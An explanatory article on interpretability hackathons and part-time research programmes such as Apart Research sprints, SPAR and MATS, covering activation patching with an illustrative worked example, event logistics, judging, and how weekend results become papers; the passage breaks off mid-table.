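# Hackathons and part-time research programmes as routes into interpretability research

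## What the programmes are and why interpretability suits short projects

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks, chiefly the language models behind chat assistants, by examining their internal workings. Developers design the training process, which produces millions or billions of numbers that nobody can simply read as rules. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch most newcomers try, looks for the specific computations that turn a given input into a given output.

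Many people first try interpretability research outside a university or company. Apart Research, a non-profit, runs weekend hackathons, which it calls sprints, where small teams write a short research report in about 48 hours. AI Safety Camp and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) run part-time projects of about three months that people can do alongside a job or degree. MATS, a funded fellowship based in Berkeley and London, takes people full time.

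### What researchers look at inside a model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that might come next. It converts the tokens into numbers, which pass through a stack of layers to produce the scores. Researchers call the numbers a model computes for a given text its activations. Activations change with the prompt, while the parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

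Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, explains why transformers can be studied piece by piece. Each position in the text has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list, so the list at any depth is a running total. A researcher can pick out one contribution to the total, replace it, and see what changes.

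Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) make these contributions. Attention heads mostly carry information from one position to another. In a sentence about a landmark, for example, they can bring the landmark's identity to the last word, where the model makes its prediction. MLPs work on each position separately and often supply stored facts. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and people still use for exercises, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. A circuit is a set of these components, with the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour.

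The simplest tool for finding out what activations represent is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Studying neurons one by one works badly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active, more readable features. Training one takes a lot of compute, but a beginner can download one that is already trained. With activation patching, unlike the other two tools, the researcher alters the model's computation and observes how the output changes.

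### One patching experiment, with numbers

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The prompts have the same language, grammar and type of answer but name different landmarks, so any effect of patching activations between them should relate to the landmark.

A model assigns each candidate token a raw number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. To score the experiment, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend subtracting the logit of a rival answer from the logit of the right answer, partly because this difference also exposes components that work against the right answer. Here the score is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". "Rome" is treated as the right answer throughout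 because the aim is to find what restores that answer.

The researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Louvre prompt without changing anything. In a third run, the researcher uses the Louvre prompt again but replaces one attention head's output at the final word with its saved output from the Colosseum run. Everything after that head runs as usual. The figures below are invented for illustration.

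| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Rome minus Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum prompt (clean) | 14.0 | 10.0 | +4.0 |
| Louvre prompt (corrupted) | 9.5 | 12.5 | −3.0 |
| Louvre prompt, one head patched | 11.2 | 12.1 | −0.9 |

The patch raised "Rome" by 1.7 and lowered "Paris" by 0.4, which moves the difference by 2.1. To compare heads with one another, researchers express that movement as a share of the whole gap between the two unpatched runs. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, gives the formula:

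share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (−0.9 + 3.0) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 2.1 / 7.0 = 0.30

The model would still answer "Paris", but one head out of 144 has closed 30% of the gap, so it is worth a closer look. A head that dealt only with English grammar would have closed almost none of it, because the grammar is the same in both prompts. The researcher then repeats the patch for the other 143 heads. The sweep takes minutes at most on a model of this size.

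### Why a beginner can get this far quickly

None of this requires a laboratory, since GPT-2 Small runs on a laptop or in a free online notebook. Open-source libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight save and overwrite activations, so the code for the experiment above is short. ARENA, a free set of coding tutorials, has exercises on patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda refer their readers to them for an introduction. The survey by Barez and colleagues comes with notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods it covers.

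Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommends in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) spending at most a month on the basics, then doing throwaway projects of one to five days each. He thinks the field is unusually easy to learn alone because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives results quickly. He also calls his own view of the field "incredibly biased", and he recruits through MATS, so he has an interest in people trying it. His call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* (2025), offers some support for his claim. He reports that five of his eight scholars in one cohort arrived with minimal experience of interpretability and were doing very well halfway through. But all eight had passed a demanding selection, so their progress is weak evidence of how an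 average beginner would do at a hackathon.

Newcomers can also take their questions from a published list. The standard one is Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, written by 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits. It describes reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and testing those hypotheses, and it identifies unsolved problems at every step. Even the first step is unsettled. The review cites evidence that a single attention head, which looks like a natural part to study, can do several unrelated jobs, as can a single neuron. On the review's account, most of the scientific and practical benefits are still some way off, but the open problems leave beginners with work to do, some of it on very small models. One of its examples is a small transformer that learned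 to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

Researchers still use the techniques a beginner learns in the first week. *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models encode causation and antithesis, patches activations and measures the logit difference between "able" and "unable", as in the Colosseum experiment but with different words. However, AI agents are starting to automate the routine part of this work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes agents that have head patching as a ready-made function. The agent supplies prompts, positions and a list of heads, and gets back the changes in probability. This mostly helps weekend teams by giving them more time to think, but it also makes a report containing only a sweep over heads less valuable than it would have been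 a few years ago.

### What stays slow

Choosing the question is probably the hardest part of research to fit into a short project. Nanda calls the skills involved "research taste", meaning the judgement to pick a good problem, drop a dead end and see which experiment would settle a point. He argues that people acquire it slowly because feedback on such decisions is poor, but that someone who has it can apply it in very little time. This is how he explains what a supervisor adds, and it helps explain why he sees each pair of scholars for only an hour and a half a week. When a reader of his guide asked how a beginner could tell, before running any experiments, whether a question broke new ground or confirmed the obvious, Nanda advised beginners not to care about this at first and to concentrate on learning how to do anything at all. That is sensible advice for a learner, but it means an organiser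 who hopes for publishable results needs somebody else to supply the question.

Good questions are also harder to find than they were. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three publication venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, which implies about 27 in 2024. The count leaves out papers published elsewhere, but the field has clearly grown, and a newcomer now has much more earlier work to check.

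Established researchers have changed their minds about what is worth doing. Nanda told applicants in 2025 that he had become fairly pessimistic about completely reverse engineering models. He preferred projects that study a model's high-level behaviour or do something useful with its internals, and he warned that sparse autoencoders make it easy to waste effort where a simpler method would do. His team at Google DeepMind takes a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They advise researchers to put a time limit on open-ended exploration, check the outcome against a concrete task, and begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. Barez and colleagues call evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the most pressing open problems, and they consider the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer to be largely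 untested. A newcomer who follows this advice will spend less time drawing circuits and more time making comparisons with a simple baseline. Such comparisons suit a short project fairly well, provided that someone has chosen the task.

Even if the head in the example does restore 30% of the gap, there are at least three possible explanations. The head might carry the identity of the landmark, carry only the city, or only suppress "Paris". The last is less likely, because "Rome" rose by far more than "Paris" fell. To separate the other two, the researcher needs new pairs of prompts, because each pair reveals only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between its two prompts.

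The direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If a later component needs two earlier ones together, restoring either alone changes nothing, and a team that patches only in that direction will miss both. Some models also contain backup heads, which take over when another head fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a head that contributes 2.0 logits would appear to contribute 0.6.

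Each of these checks is quick to run, but learning that they are needed takes time, and published work is not always a good model to follow. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers in the field and found none with a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims. They chose the ten deliberately, so the result does not give a rate for the field, but a second audit of 30 papers with two human coders had similar results. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, researchers have no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. Mentors and hackathon judges therefore have to use their own judgement, and they will sometimes disagree.

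Large models are slow to work with for more ordinary reasons. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes of memory even without saved activations, many times what a free notebook offers. As Barez and colleagues note, most techniques for finding circuits explain why a model chose one particular token, whereas the behaviours that worry safety researchers often span many. Many recent models also contain "experts", blocks of which only a few are active for any input. A patch in an early layer may change which experts are active in later layers, and the researcher then can't separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the change in experts. A weekend team is better off using a small model and making more modest claims.

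### The four formats in hours

The formats differ in how much time they give people for the slow parts, and in who is at hand to help.

| Format | Length | Hours a week | Total hours | Selection | Pay | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon (Apart Research) | One weekend | Single event | Up to 48 | Open to anyone | Prizes for the best reports | An opening talk; judges read the reports afterwards |
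| Project led by a newcomer (AI Safety Camp) | About 3 months | About 10 | About 130 | Project lead picks the team | Usually none | Project lead, who need not be an established researcher |
| Project under a mentor (SPAR) | 3 months | 5–20 | 65–260 | Mentor picks from applicants | Usually none | Experienced researcher |
| Full-time residency (MATS) | 10–12 weeks | 40 | 480 over 12 weeks | Several stages, with tests and references | Stipend | Mentor for at least an hour a week, plus a research manager |

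The part-time totals assume 13 weeks. SPAR's spring 2026 round ran from 16 February to 16 May and required no previous research experience. It offered more than 130 projects, though some were in governance, security and biosecurity. A hackathon's 48 hours include sleep, so participants work well under 48 hours.

For MATS, the total of 480 hours is if anything too low. The summer 2025 cohort, with 98 fellows and 57 mentors, had a ten-week research phase, or 400 hours. MATS also funds extensions of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for one. At 40 hours a week, a six-month extension adds about 1,040 hours, more than twice the length of the main programme, so a paper by a MATS fellow may rest on far more than 480 hours of work.

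Some fellows have also done substantial research before the main programme starts. Nanda's applicants spend 12 to 20 hours on a research problem of their own choosing and send him a write-up. About 32 go on to five paid weeks online, and about eight of those continue to the 12 weeks in person. The application task is roughly the size of a hackathon project. Nanda writes in the comments under his guide that many complete newcomers spend a weekend on it, and he expects this to teach them more about whether the work suits them than reading would.

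Participants who learn that the work does not suit them have learned something useful, but funders mostly hope for people who carry on. A continuing researcher is a past participant who spends most of their working time on AI safety or interpretability research at least a year after the programme. Someone who wrote one good report and went back to their old job does not count, and neither does someone who took an administrative post at a safety organisation. Anyone who runs, joins or pays for one of these programmes therefore needs to know what research it produces and which participants become continuing researchers.

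## Running a weekend interpretability hackathon

Apart Research ran its first interpretability hackathon on 11–13 November 2022, online and at sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. Teams of one to six people started on Friday evening and had to submit a PDF report by early Sunday afternoon, about 43 hours later. They probably worked far fewer hours than that, since the average at Apart's previous hackathon was 17, close to what Nanda asks of his applicants. Nanda co-hosted the November event, and its public page, Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon*, lists 25 entries.

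### Choosing a theme and a partner

The theme in 2022 was simply interpretability. One team investigated why Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, repeats itself when a recording ends in silence, and another studied a small model that had learned to play a one-armed bandit. A broad theme lets people use what they already know, but judges must rank projects that have almost nothing in common. Apart gave its later interpretability events narrower themes and built the events around a company's tools.

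The company involved in the November 2024 Reprogramming AI Models hackathon was Goodfire, which develops interpretability software. Its toolkit let teams see which sparse autoencoder features were active in a language model and turn them up or down. According to the EPFL AI Team's *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon@EPFL*, participants at the Lausanne site got free model access, mentoring and a chance to win prizes of up to $2,000. AISIG's *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon*, the announcement for a site in Groningen, invited projects on features, new tools and dashboards. One team at the event trained a classifier to tell safe prompts from adversarial ones (prompts designed to draw out harmful answers), using feature activations from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The classifier worked, but the team stressed that the result needed further validation.

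A partner saves a weekend team much of the setup and can give it access to large models. Goodfire later released Ember, a hosted service that runs Llama 3.3 70B, a model far too big for a free notebook. But the partner's tool largely determines the method in advance. Nanda warns that people waste effort on sparse autoencoders where something simpler would do, and teams at such an event have little reason to try the simpler method. A judge of the classifier project would want to see it compared with the same classifier trained on raw activations, or just on the words of the prompts. If most entries are demonstrations of the partner's product, the theme was too close to that product.

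Apart's event with Martian, from 30 May to 1 June 2025, strayed further from interpretability. Martian develops routers, software that sends each prompt to whichever language model should answer it best. Its routers rely on "judges", language models that each grade an answer for one quality, such as factuality or conciseness. Faustino and Avalos describe the second-placed entry, which dealt with how to combine the grades of several judges, in *Approximating human preferences using a multi-judge learned*. The team of four took 10,000 pairs of prompts and answers and had a large Llama model score them while playing eight different people. Ten judges graded the same answers. The team then trained two small models to predict the simulated human scores from the ten grades. One was a neural network with a single hidden layer, and the other was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate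 curve for each judge.

The network explained 57% of the variation in the scores and the additive model 56%, compared with 24% for a plain average of the grades. This comparison somewhat favours the trained models, because the team fitted them, but not the average, to the simulated scores. A linear regression would have been a stronger baseline. Perhaps the most interesting finding came after the weekend, when Avalos plotted the additive model's curves. They rose steadily for relevance, reasoning and style, but were flat or erratic for harmlessness, privacy and bias, so the safety grades had little effect on the combined score. Since the team treated the ten judges as black boxes and examined only the small model on top, this is interpretability in a loose sense at best. An organiser who wants work on the internals of language models has to write that into the judging criteria.

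Apart's organisers also advise keeping the event to a weekend. The few one-day events they ran were good for brainstorming but too short for an original project. People with jobs stay away from longer events because they expect to lose to those with free weekdays, and people given three weeks often spend less time on a project than people given two days. These claims are based on the organisers' experience of running many hackathons, not on a measured comparison.

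### Starter code and project ideas

Nanda opened the 2022 event with a 90-minute introduction to the EasyTransformer library, now called TransformerLens, and Apart supplied starter code. Apart's organisers aim for code so complete that a participant could copy it, type two commands and have something worth submitting. Small changes then produce an original project. The organisers say that participants rarely if ever hand in the template under a new title.

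Judging by their project titles, some teams in 2022 seem to have applied a known analysis to a new model. One looked for induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, in a small eight-layer model. Another studied how a different version of GPT-2 Small identifies the recipient in a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop and John gave a drink to". This is a sound plan for a weekend because the team knows roughly what a right answer should look like. Teams that want to try something newer need a list of ideas, because finding a good question takes a long time. Apart's list that year included reconstructing a model's input from its activations.

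Organisers can easily overlook computing. In June 2026 Apart and local groups ran the Global South AI Safety Hackathon at 17 physical hubs in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. The event also covered governance and security, so it is better evidence about how to run a hackathon than about interpretability. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* (2026), a frank account by the hub's organiser, describes a site with unreliable internet and no credits for computing or paid models. Participants used their own mobile data and paid for their own GPUs. A team without money would have had to choose a smaller project.

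### Who signs up and who turns up

Apart's events are normally open to anyone. This suits an event meant to help people find out whether they like the work, but the organiser can't know how many will come. Before its first hackathon, earlier in 2022, Apart asked people to sign up only if they expected to attend. It got 29 sign-ups and 15 participants.

In Bogotá the organiser had room for about 40 people and chose among applicants. Besides filling in Apart's usual form, applicants had to name a problem they would like to work on and say how they would begin. The organiser thinks these answers predicted the quality of a submission better than credentials did. That is plausible, since the question asks for a small sample of the work, but the organiser's account contains no figures to support it. Nearly all the applicants came through direct messages to professors and local technology groups,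 while paid advertising on LinkedIn brought in only one.

| Event | Signed up or applied | Took part | Share | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart's first hackathon, 2022 | 29 | 15 | 52% | Not stated |
| Interpretability, November 2022 | 147 | About 70 submitted | 48% | 25 |
| Mexico (two hubs and online), June 2026 | 106 | 65 attended | 61% | 19 |
| Bogotá, June 2026 | 179 applied, about 60 accepted | 33 attended, 25 submitted | 55% of those accepted attended | 11 |

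The Mexican figures come from *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (AI Safety México, Montalvo and colleagues, 2026). "Took part" means attended in some rows and submitted something in others, depending on what the organiser counted. The drop from 179 to 25 in Bogotá was mostly due to selection, as the organiser turned down two thirds of the applicants. Of the 60 people accepted, about 27 did not come, and another eight came on Friday but had no part in a report. Only these last two losses can point to a problem with the event, and a national election on the Sunday explains some of them.

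The Bogotá organiser advises accepting about 50% more people than there is room for, but by the hub's own figures that is too few. If 55% of accepted people attend, an organiser needs to accept about 73 to fill 40 places. Bogotá accepted too few people and had food left over, though accepting too many can leave some people without a desk.

Reports on these events should count sign-ups and participants separately, because signing up takes little effort and may reflect only brief curiosity. Suppose that ten people from the November 2022 event became continuing researchers. The conversion rate would be 7% of those who signed up or 14% of those who submitted a report, so a reader who did not know which denominator was used could mistakenly conclude that one event was twice as effective as another.

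Sign-up figures also go out of date. *AI Safety & Cybersecurity*, an announcement published before the Global South event, listed 328 sign-ups and eight hubs. The event had 17 hubs when it took place, so dividing the final 216 submissions by 328 would not give a reliable submission rate. In Bengaluru, 81 people had marked themselves as going on the hub's page, Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. The city produced 14 projects, which would mean about 42 participants if each team had three people.

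By the locations that teams gave, 130 of the 216 submissions came from the 17 hub cities and 86 from elsewhere, so a funder who pays only for hubs supports only part of the event. Projects are also hard to count. Apart's catalogue has 14 from the two Mexican hub cities, whereas AI Safety México and colleagues count 19 for their event. Remote teams may account for the difference.

### Forming teams and mentoring them

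Apart's organisers have tried several ways to put strangers into teams and found that matching people by idea works better than matching them by background. They get participants to post and discuss ideas online before the event. Trajectory Labs' page for the 2025 Toronto site, *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon*, strongly recommended registering at least a week ahead so that people could arrive with an idea and teammates. Early matching favours people who are already keen and organised, so an organiser who wants complete beginners should also hold a matching session on Friday.

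The Bogotá hackathon suffered from a lack of preparation. The organiser published no list of who was coming or what they wanted to build, and team formation on Friday was confusing. One strong participant left partly because he could not tell who would be good to work with. The opening talks may have made this worse. A volunteer gave an introduction that the organiser had not reviewed, followed by a recorded talk on technical safety, and neither held the audience's attention.

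The two Mexican hubs began with a three-hour practice hackathon, which showed that many participants expected to build a product, as people do at most hackathons, and had no research question. The mentors still had time to redirect them. Without the practice session, the misunderstanding might not have surfaced until Sunday, when a team presented a working app that didn't test a research question.

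A hackathon mentor can tell a team that its question is too big or that its control is missing, though two days is too short to teach research taste. To give this feedback, mentors have to be available after the opening talk. At Apart Research's *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon*, the San Francisco site scheduled mentor check-ins for the second day, when a team has something to show and can still change course. The Mexican hubs had six mentors for 65 people. Bogotá had good governance mentors on site, but its best technical mentors were online, and technical teams told the organiser they needed more help in person. This would be a serious gap at an interpretability event, where somebody has to look at the code and the plots.

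Participants like having mentors. *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective* reports that participants rated the mentors' help 4.4 out of 5 at an event where 76% of them had not heard of AI safety before. Such ratings reflect gratitude as much as usefulness, and none of these events compared mentored teams with unmentored ones.

Mentors should not give up on a team that looks lost late in the weekend. Apart's organisers say that participants often have no working code, or even no project idea, on Sunday morning and still win. They attribute this to the day and a half spent trying things and discarding them.

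### The report and the judging

Teams at the Global South event had to write a report of four to eight pages. Judges in other countries can read a report when it suits them, and writing down its method makes a team more likely to notice what it failed to check. But writing takes time away from experiments, and some beginners would rather give a demonstration. Apart supplies a template meant to answer every question about what to submit.

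Apart usually judges projects on whether they advance the topic, matter for AI safety, and use a sound method that others can reproduce. In November 2022 participants also scored one another's projects. The event page shows 217 ratings, each on five criteria, or about nine per entry. Nanda and Esben Kran of Apart made the final choice. Peer rating takes little work to organise and gets participants to read other people's work, but most of the raters were probably new to the subject and could easily have missed some of the points Nanda made in his comments on the winning entries.

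One winning team, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Oscar Persson and Jochem Hölscher, tested ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that changes some of a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. After an edit to place the Louvre in Rome, the model should complete "The Louvre is in" with "Rome", and its other answers should stay the same. But when the team gave the edited model the prompt "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", it also answered "Rome". They called this a "loud fact" because any mention of the Louvre triggered it, even when the question was about something else.

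The standard test for such side effects, known as specificity, checks that the model still answers unrelated questions correctly. It missed the problem because its questions do not mention the edited subject. The team proposed a harder test, Specificity+, and predicted that it would catch the problem, but had not yet confirmed this. They also found that the edited model did not make the obvious inference that the Louvre was now in Italy. Ordinary retraining on the new fact seemed to do better on that inference and to produce loud facts less often. Nanda called the example clever and minimal and wanted the team to write it up publicly. In fairness to ROME's developers, he also thought their own tests were better than those in most other papers. The result fitted into a weekend because it needed only one well-chosen prompt rather than a large experiment.

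Lucas Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil studied the backup heads that take over when a researcher disables another attention head. Researchers can disable a head in several ways, such as setting its output to zero or replacing it with the output from an unrelated prompt. The team found similar backup behaviour whichever way they did it, which is evidence that the behaviour isn't an artefact of one method. They also found "backup backup heads", which take over when the backups fail too. Nanda liked this discovery best. He wanted to know why the backup heads respond at all and whether they react to one particular direction in the activations, but the team had not had time to find out.

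Alex Foote, working alone, wrote a program to show what makes a given neuron respond. It takes a text that strongly activates the neuron and deletes words until it finds the shortest fragment that still does so. A second language model then swaps individual words for likely alternatives, to see which changes switch the neuron off. For one neuron, small changes to a string of code-like symbols reduced the activation from 2.90 to 0.03. Nanda, who was a judge, called the project "really awesome" and offered to help turn it into a tool. He also pointed out that some of the program's edits were useless. In a GPT-style model, the activation at one word depends only on that word and the words before it, so deleting or replacing later words has no effect on it.

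A fourth winning team searched a Connect Four program for concepts that humans use to play the game. Nanda thought they had not made much progress but gave them credit for an original idea. An organiser has to decide whether to reward ideas in this way, which encourages ambitious beginners but makes a prize weaker evidence that the winner can carry out research.

Rankings of hubs should be read with similar care. Six of Bogotá's 11 projects placed in the top fifth of the 216 submissions, compared with about two for an average hub of that size. In Mexico, where no participant had research experience in AI safety, one of 19 projects reached the top fifth, compared with an average of about four. The Bogotá organiser had given preference to applicants who already knew something about AI safety, so selection may account for much of the gap.

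### Prizes and the invitation to continue

Prizes at these events are small. Apart gave out $2,200 in November 2022, and in 2026 six winning teams received $1,000 each. Apart reserved three of the 2026 prizes for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. Colombian teams won all three Latin American prizes, and two of those teams were from the Bogotá hub. Regional prizes let more places point to a local success, but a winner in one region may not have beaten the runners-up in another, so the overall ranking is better for comparing projects.

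For someone who wants a research career, an invitation to keep working is probably worth more than $1,000. Apart offers the best teams a place in its Fellowship, which provides mentoring for further research, and several of the projects from 2022 became papers. One Mexican project, on AI regulation, won a place in 2026. Without such an offer, momentum tends to fade. The Bogotá organiser held a reunion and individual meetings after the event, but did this in the evenings around a full-time job, which limited everything else they could do.

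Surveys taken at the end of a weekend are a poor guide to who will continue. After the November 2022 event, 28 people put their chance of working on interpretability at 60% on average, up from 52.5%. They were fewer than half of those who submitted a report, and people who enjoyed the event were probably more likely to answer. In Bogotá, 14 of 16 respondents said they were trying to move into AI safety, but the organiser advises readers to treat that figure with caution.

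### What AI agents have changed

In 2022, a team had to write and debug most of its own code. Coding agents now do much of this and can also run standard experiments such as head patching, so a beginner can get a first result within hours. One newcomer at Apart's Secret Loyalties Hackathon in July 2026 published a full paper, *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*, with open-source code for automated tests of language models, but said that further research must show whether the method is reliable. Agents also help organisers. The Bogotá organiser, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, prepared the event in six weeks, using agents to build the website and draft messages to possible applicants.

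Most of the evidence on how AI agents affect hackathons comes from outside interpretability. Polinsky (2026), who has judged more than a dozen software hackathons, writes in *The AI Hackathon Effect* that demonstrations used to break and now generally work. At least one hackathon, held in San Francisco in 2025, ran a rough randomised trial by assigning 37 teams at random to work with or without AI. Three teams from each side reached the final, according to The Decoder's *"Man vs. Machine" hackathon split teams into human and AI-assisted*. Six finalists are too few to show much, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

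OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a larger contest, in which over 1,000 people competed for eight weeks to train the best language model that would fit into 16 megabytes. The vast majority of those who submitted said they had used agents. Agents let people try speculative ideas that would once have taken too long, which is the main benefit a weekend team can hope for. But many entries were small variations on the current leader, and when an entry that broke the rules got a very good score, other people's agents sometimes copied it and built on it. On some days hundreds of entries arrived, and OpenAI had to build a bot to pick out those that needed a human reviewer.

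An interpretability report has no score that judges can check by rerunning the code, as OpenAI could with a record-breaking entry, and a wrong explanation can come with clean code and attractive plots. An agent can also run 50 variations of an experiment overnight, and the team may then write up the one that worked, perhaps without realising how likely it was that at least one would. Judges should ask how many things a team tried.

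Apart's rules on AI use are unclear. Its page for the San Francisco site in 2025 sets no rule, and the Bogotá account mentions none for 2026, so entrants should ask beforehand. A ban would be hard to enforce. An organiser of the Australian student hackathon Unihack told Information Age's *Australians top international hackathon competition* that it would be "really weird" to forbid what everyone in the industry uses. Requiring disclosure seems better. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the Alignment Research Center encourages contestants to use language models provided they are open about it, and it accepts model-written code if people can understand it. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires a section on AI use in its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* and does not count that section towards the page limit. A hackathon could add a similar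 half-page section to its template.

In 2022, a polished report with working code was fairly good evidence that a team could program and understood its method. Now it mainly shows that the team finished, and perhaps that it can direct an AI agent. To learn more, a judge has to talk to the team. Daniel Hernández, a mentor in Guadalajara, was persuaded that his teams understood their projects because they could explain where their solutions failed and what they had assumed. He had helped them and may have been generous, but those were the right things to look for. A judge could also ask a team to predict the result of an experiment it has not run, or ask someone who wrote a program like Foote's what happens when they delete the words after the one that activates the neuron.

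Ten minutes of questions for each of the 25 entries in November 2022 would have taken about four hours. The 216 submissions of 2026 would take 36 hours, so a large event can question only its finalists. A future mentor or employer will have to question the other participants.

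## Developing a weekend result into a paper

A hackathon report usually contains a first result that nobody has had time to check. To turn it into a paper, a team has to repeat the experiment on more models and examples, compare the results with those of a simpler method, and find out who has done similar work. At least two of the 25 entries from Apart's November 2022 interpretability hackathon became papers, each after five or six more months. Apart has since set up a procedure for this follow-up work, which it offers to a small share of its participants.

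### Apart's Studio and Fellowship

Apart began in 2023 with a single follow-up programme, the Fellowship, and added a shorter one, the Studio, before it in late 2024. Apart Research reported in November 2025 that the Studio takes four to six weeks and the Fellowship four to six months. Its undated page *A Global AI Safety Research Community* describes the steps in more detail and gives slightly different lengths, partly because it counts the time a team spends writing up its hackathon project.

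| Step | Length | What the team produces | Help from Apart | Who continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon | 48 hours | Short report | Talks, starter code, judges' comments | Teams behind the top 5–20% of projects |
| Studio: write-up | 2–3 weeks | Blog post | Feedback on the post | Teams whose post Apart accepts |
| Studio: proposal | 4–5 weeks | Research proposal | Guides, feedback sessions, computing credits | About 40% of participants |
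| Fellowship | 12–24 weeks | Paper | The same, plus a project manager and closer contact with advisers | |

A team's hackathon report serves as its application, and invited teams have about two weeks to turn the report into a public blog post. Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application* asks for a meaningful improvement on the original, with less jargon, better plots, more samples, an analysis of uncertainty, and an explanation of why nobody has done the work before. It warns teams against improving the method at this point, since they are likely to take on more than they can finish. This is good advice for a two-week deadline, but if the method has a flaw, a larger sample will repeat it.

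Teams whose posts Apart accepts then write a research proposal, which can double as a grant application. Apart tells them to expect to direct their own work. According to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, participants can book feedback sessions in a voice channel and fill in a five-minute progress form every week, but nobody assigns them tasks. Apart then chooses the proposals that suit its Fellowship. It also looks for people with commitment, enough free time and the ability to work in a remote team, and it may place a reliable person on another team even if it rejects their proposal.

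Fellows get a research project manager but normally no stipend. The project managers provide most of the support and outside experts are only lightly involved, so Apart can take on a team without first finding it a mentor. In the partnered fellowships, which last about 16 weeks, another organisation supplies both the topic and the mentor. Some of these accept people who have never entered a hackathon. For example, Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* (May 2026) advertises part-time places on mentors' projects, though in formal methods and security rather than interpretability.

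Apart asks fellows for at least ten hours a week, so the work after the hackathon takes each fellow between 190 and 320 hours. Participants in Apart's first hackathon spent an average of 17 hours on it, which would be less than a tenth of a fellow's total work on a paper.

If Apart invites 5–20% of projects, and 40% of the people in the Studio continue, then 2–8% of hackathon projects reach the Fellowship, or at most two from an event with 25 entries. This estimate is rough because the first percentage is a share of projects and the second is a share of people. Apart calls dropping people after either of the first two stages "a feature". It had about four full-time staff in November 2025 and prefers to concentrate their time on the most promising people. Those who leave keep whatever they have written.

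There is a good case for selecting fellows in stages. A hackathon can admit anyone because it guarantees nothing afterwards, and a long fellowship for every participant would be impossible to staff. But someone who stops after the Studio has put in 70 or 80 unpaid hours. That is easier for working professionals, who make up 74% of Apart's participants, than for a student who needs a paid job in the evenings. A 48-hour report is also a noisy measure of ability, because a team with a good mentor in the room will look better than one that spent Saturday fixing its code. In a funding request written around the end of 2023, Apart Research said the Fellowship could fail by choosing the wrong fellows or by discouraging talented people who had arrived motivated. One remedy it proposed was to judge candidates on a trial period as well as on the hackathon, and the Studio now serves roughly as that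 trial.

### The editing test that missed loud facts

During its hackathon, the team that studied the fact-editing method ROME found one example of a "loud fact", the Louvre edit that spilled over into unrelated answers. The team predicted that a harder test would catch the problem, but had not yet tried one. Six months later, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) reported the results of that test in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. They confirmed in the acknowledgements that they had run the first versions of the experiments at Apart's hackathon.

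They started from CounterFact, a benchmark that ROME's developers built from 21,919 false statements. For each statement, a researcher edits the model to assert it, then asks questions about related subjects whose answers should stay the same. For instance, after an edit that makes English Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the model should still give French as Montesquieu's. The new version, CounterFact+, only adds the edited statement before the same question, which is enough to trigger loud facts.

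A model passes a question if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the edited one. The table shows the pass rates for GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads the edit over several layers. The fine-tuning here is ordinary retraining with tight limits on how much the parameters can change.

| Edit to GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop in points |
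|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% | 20 |
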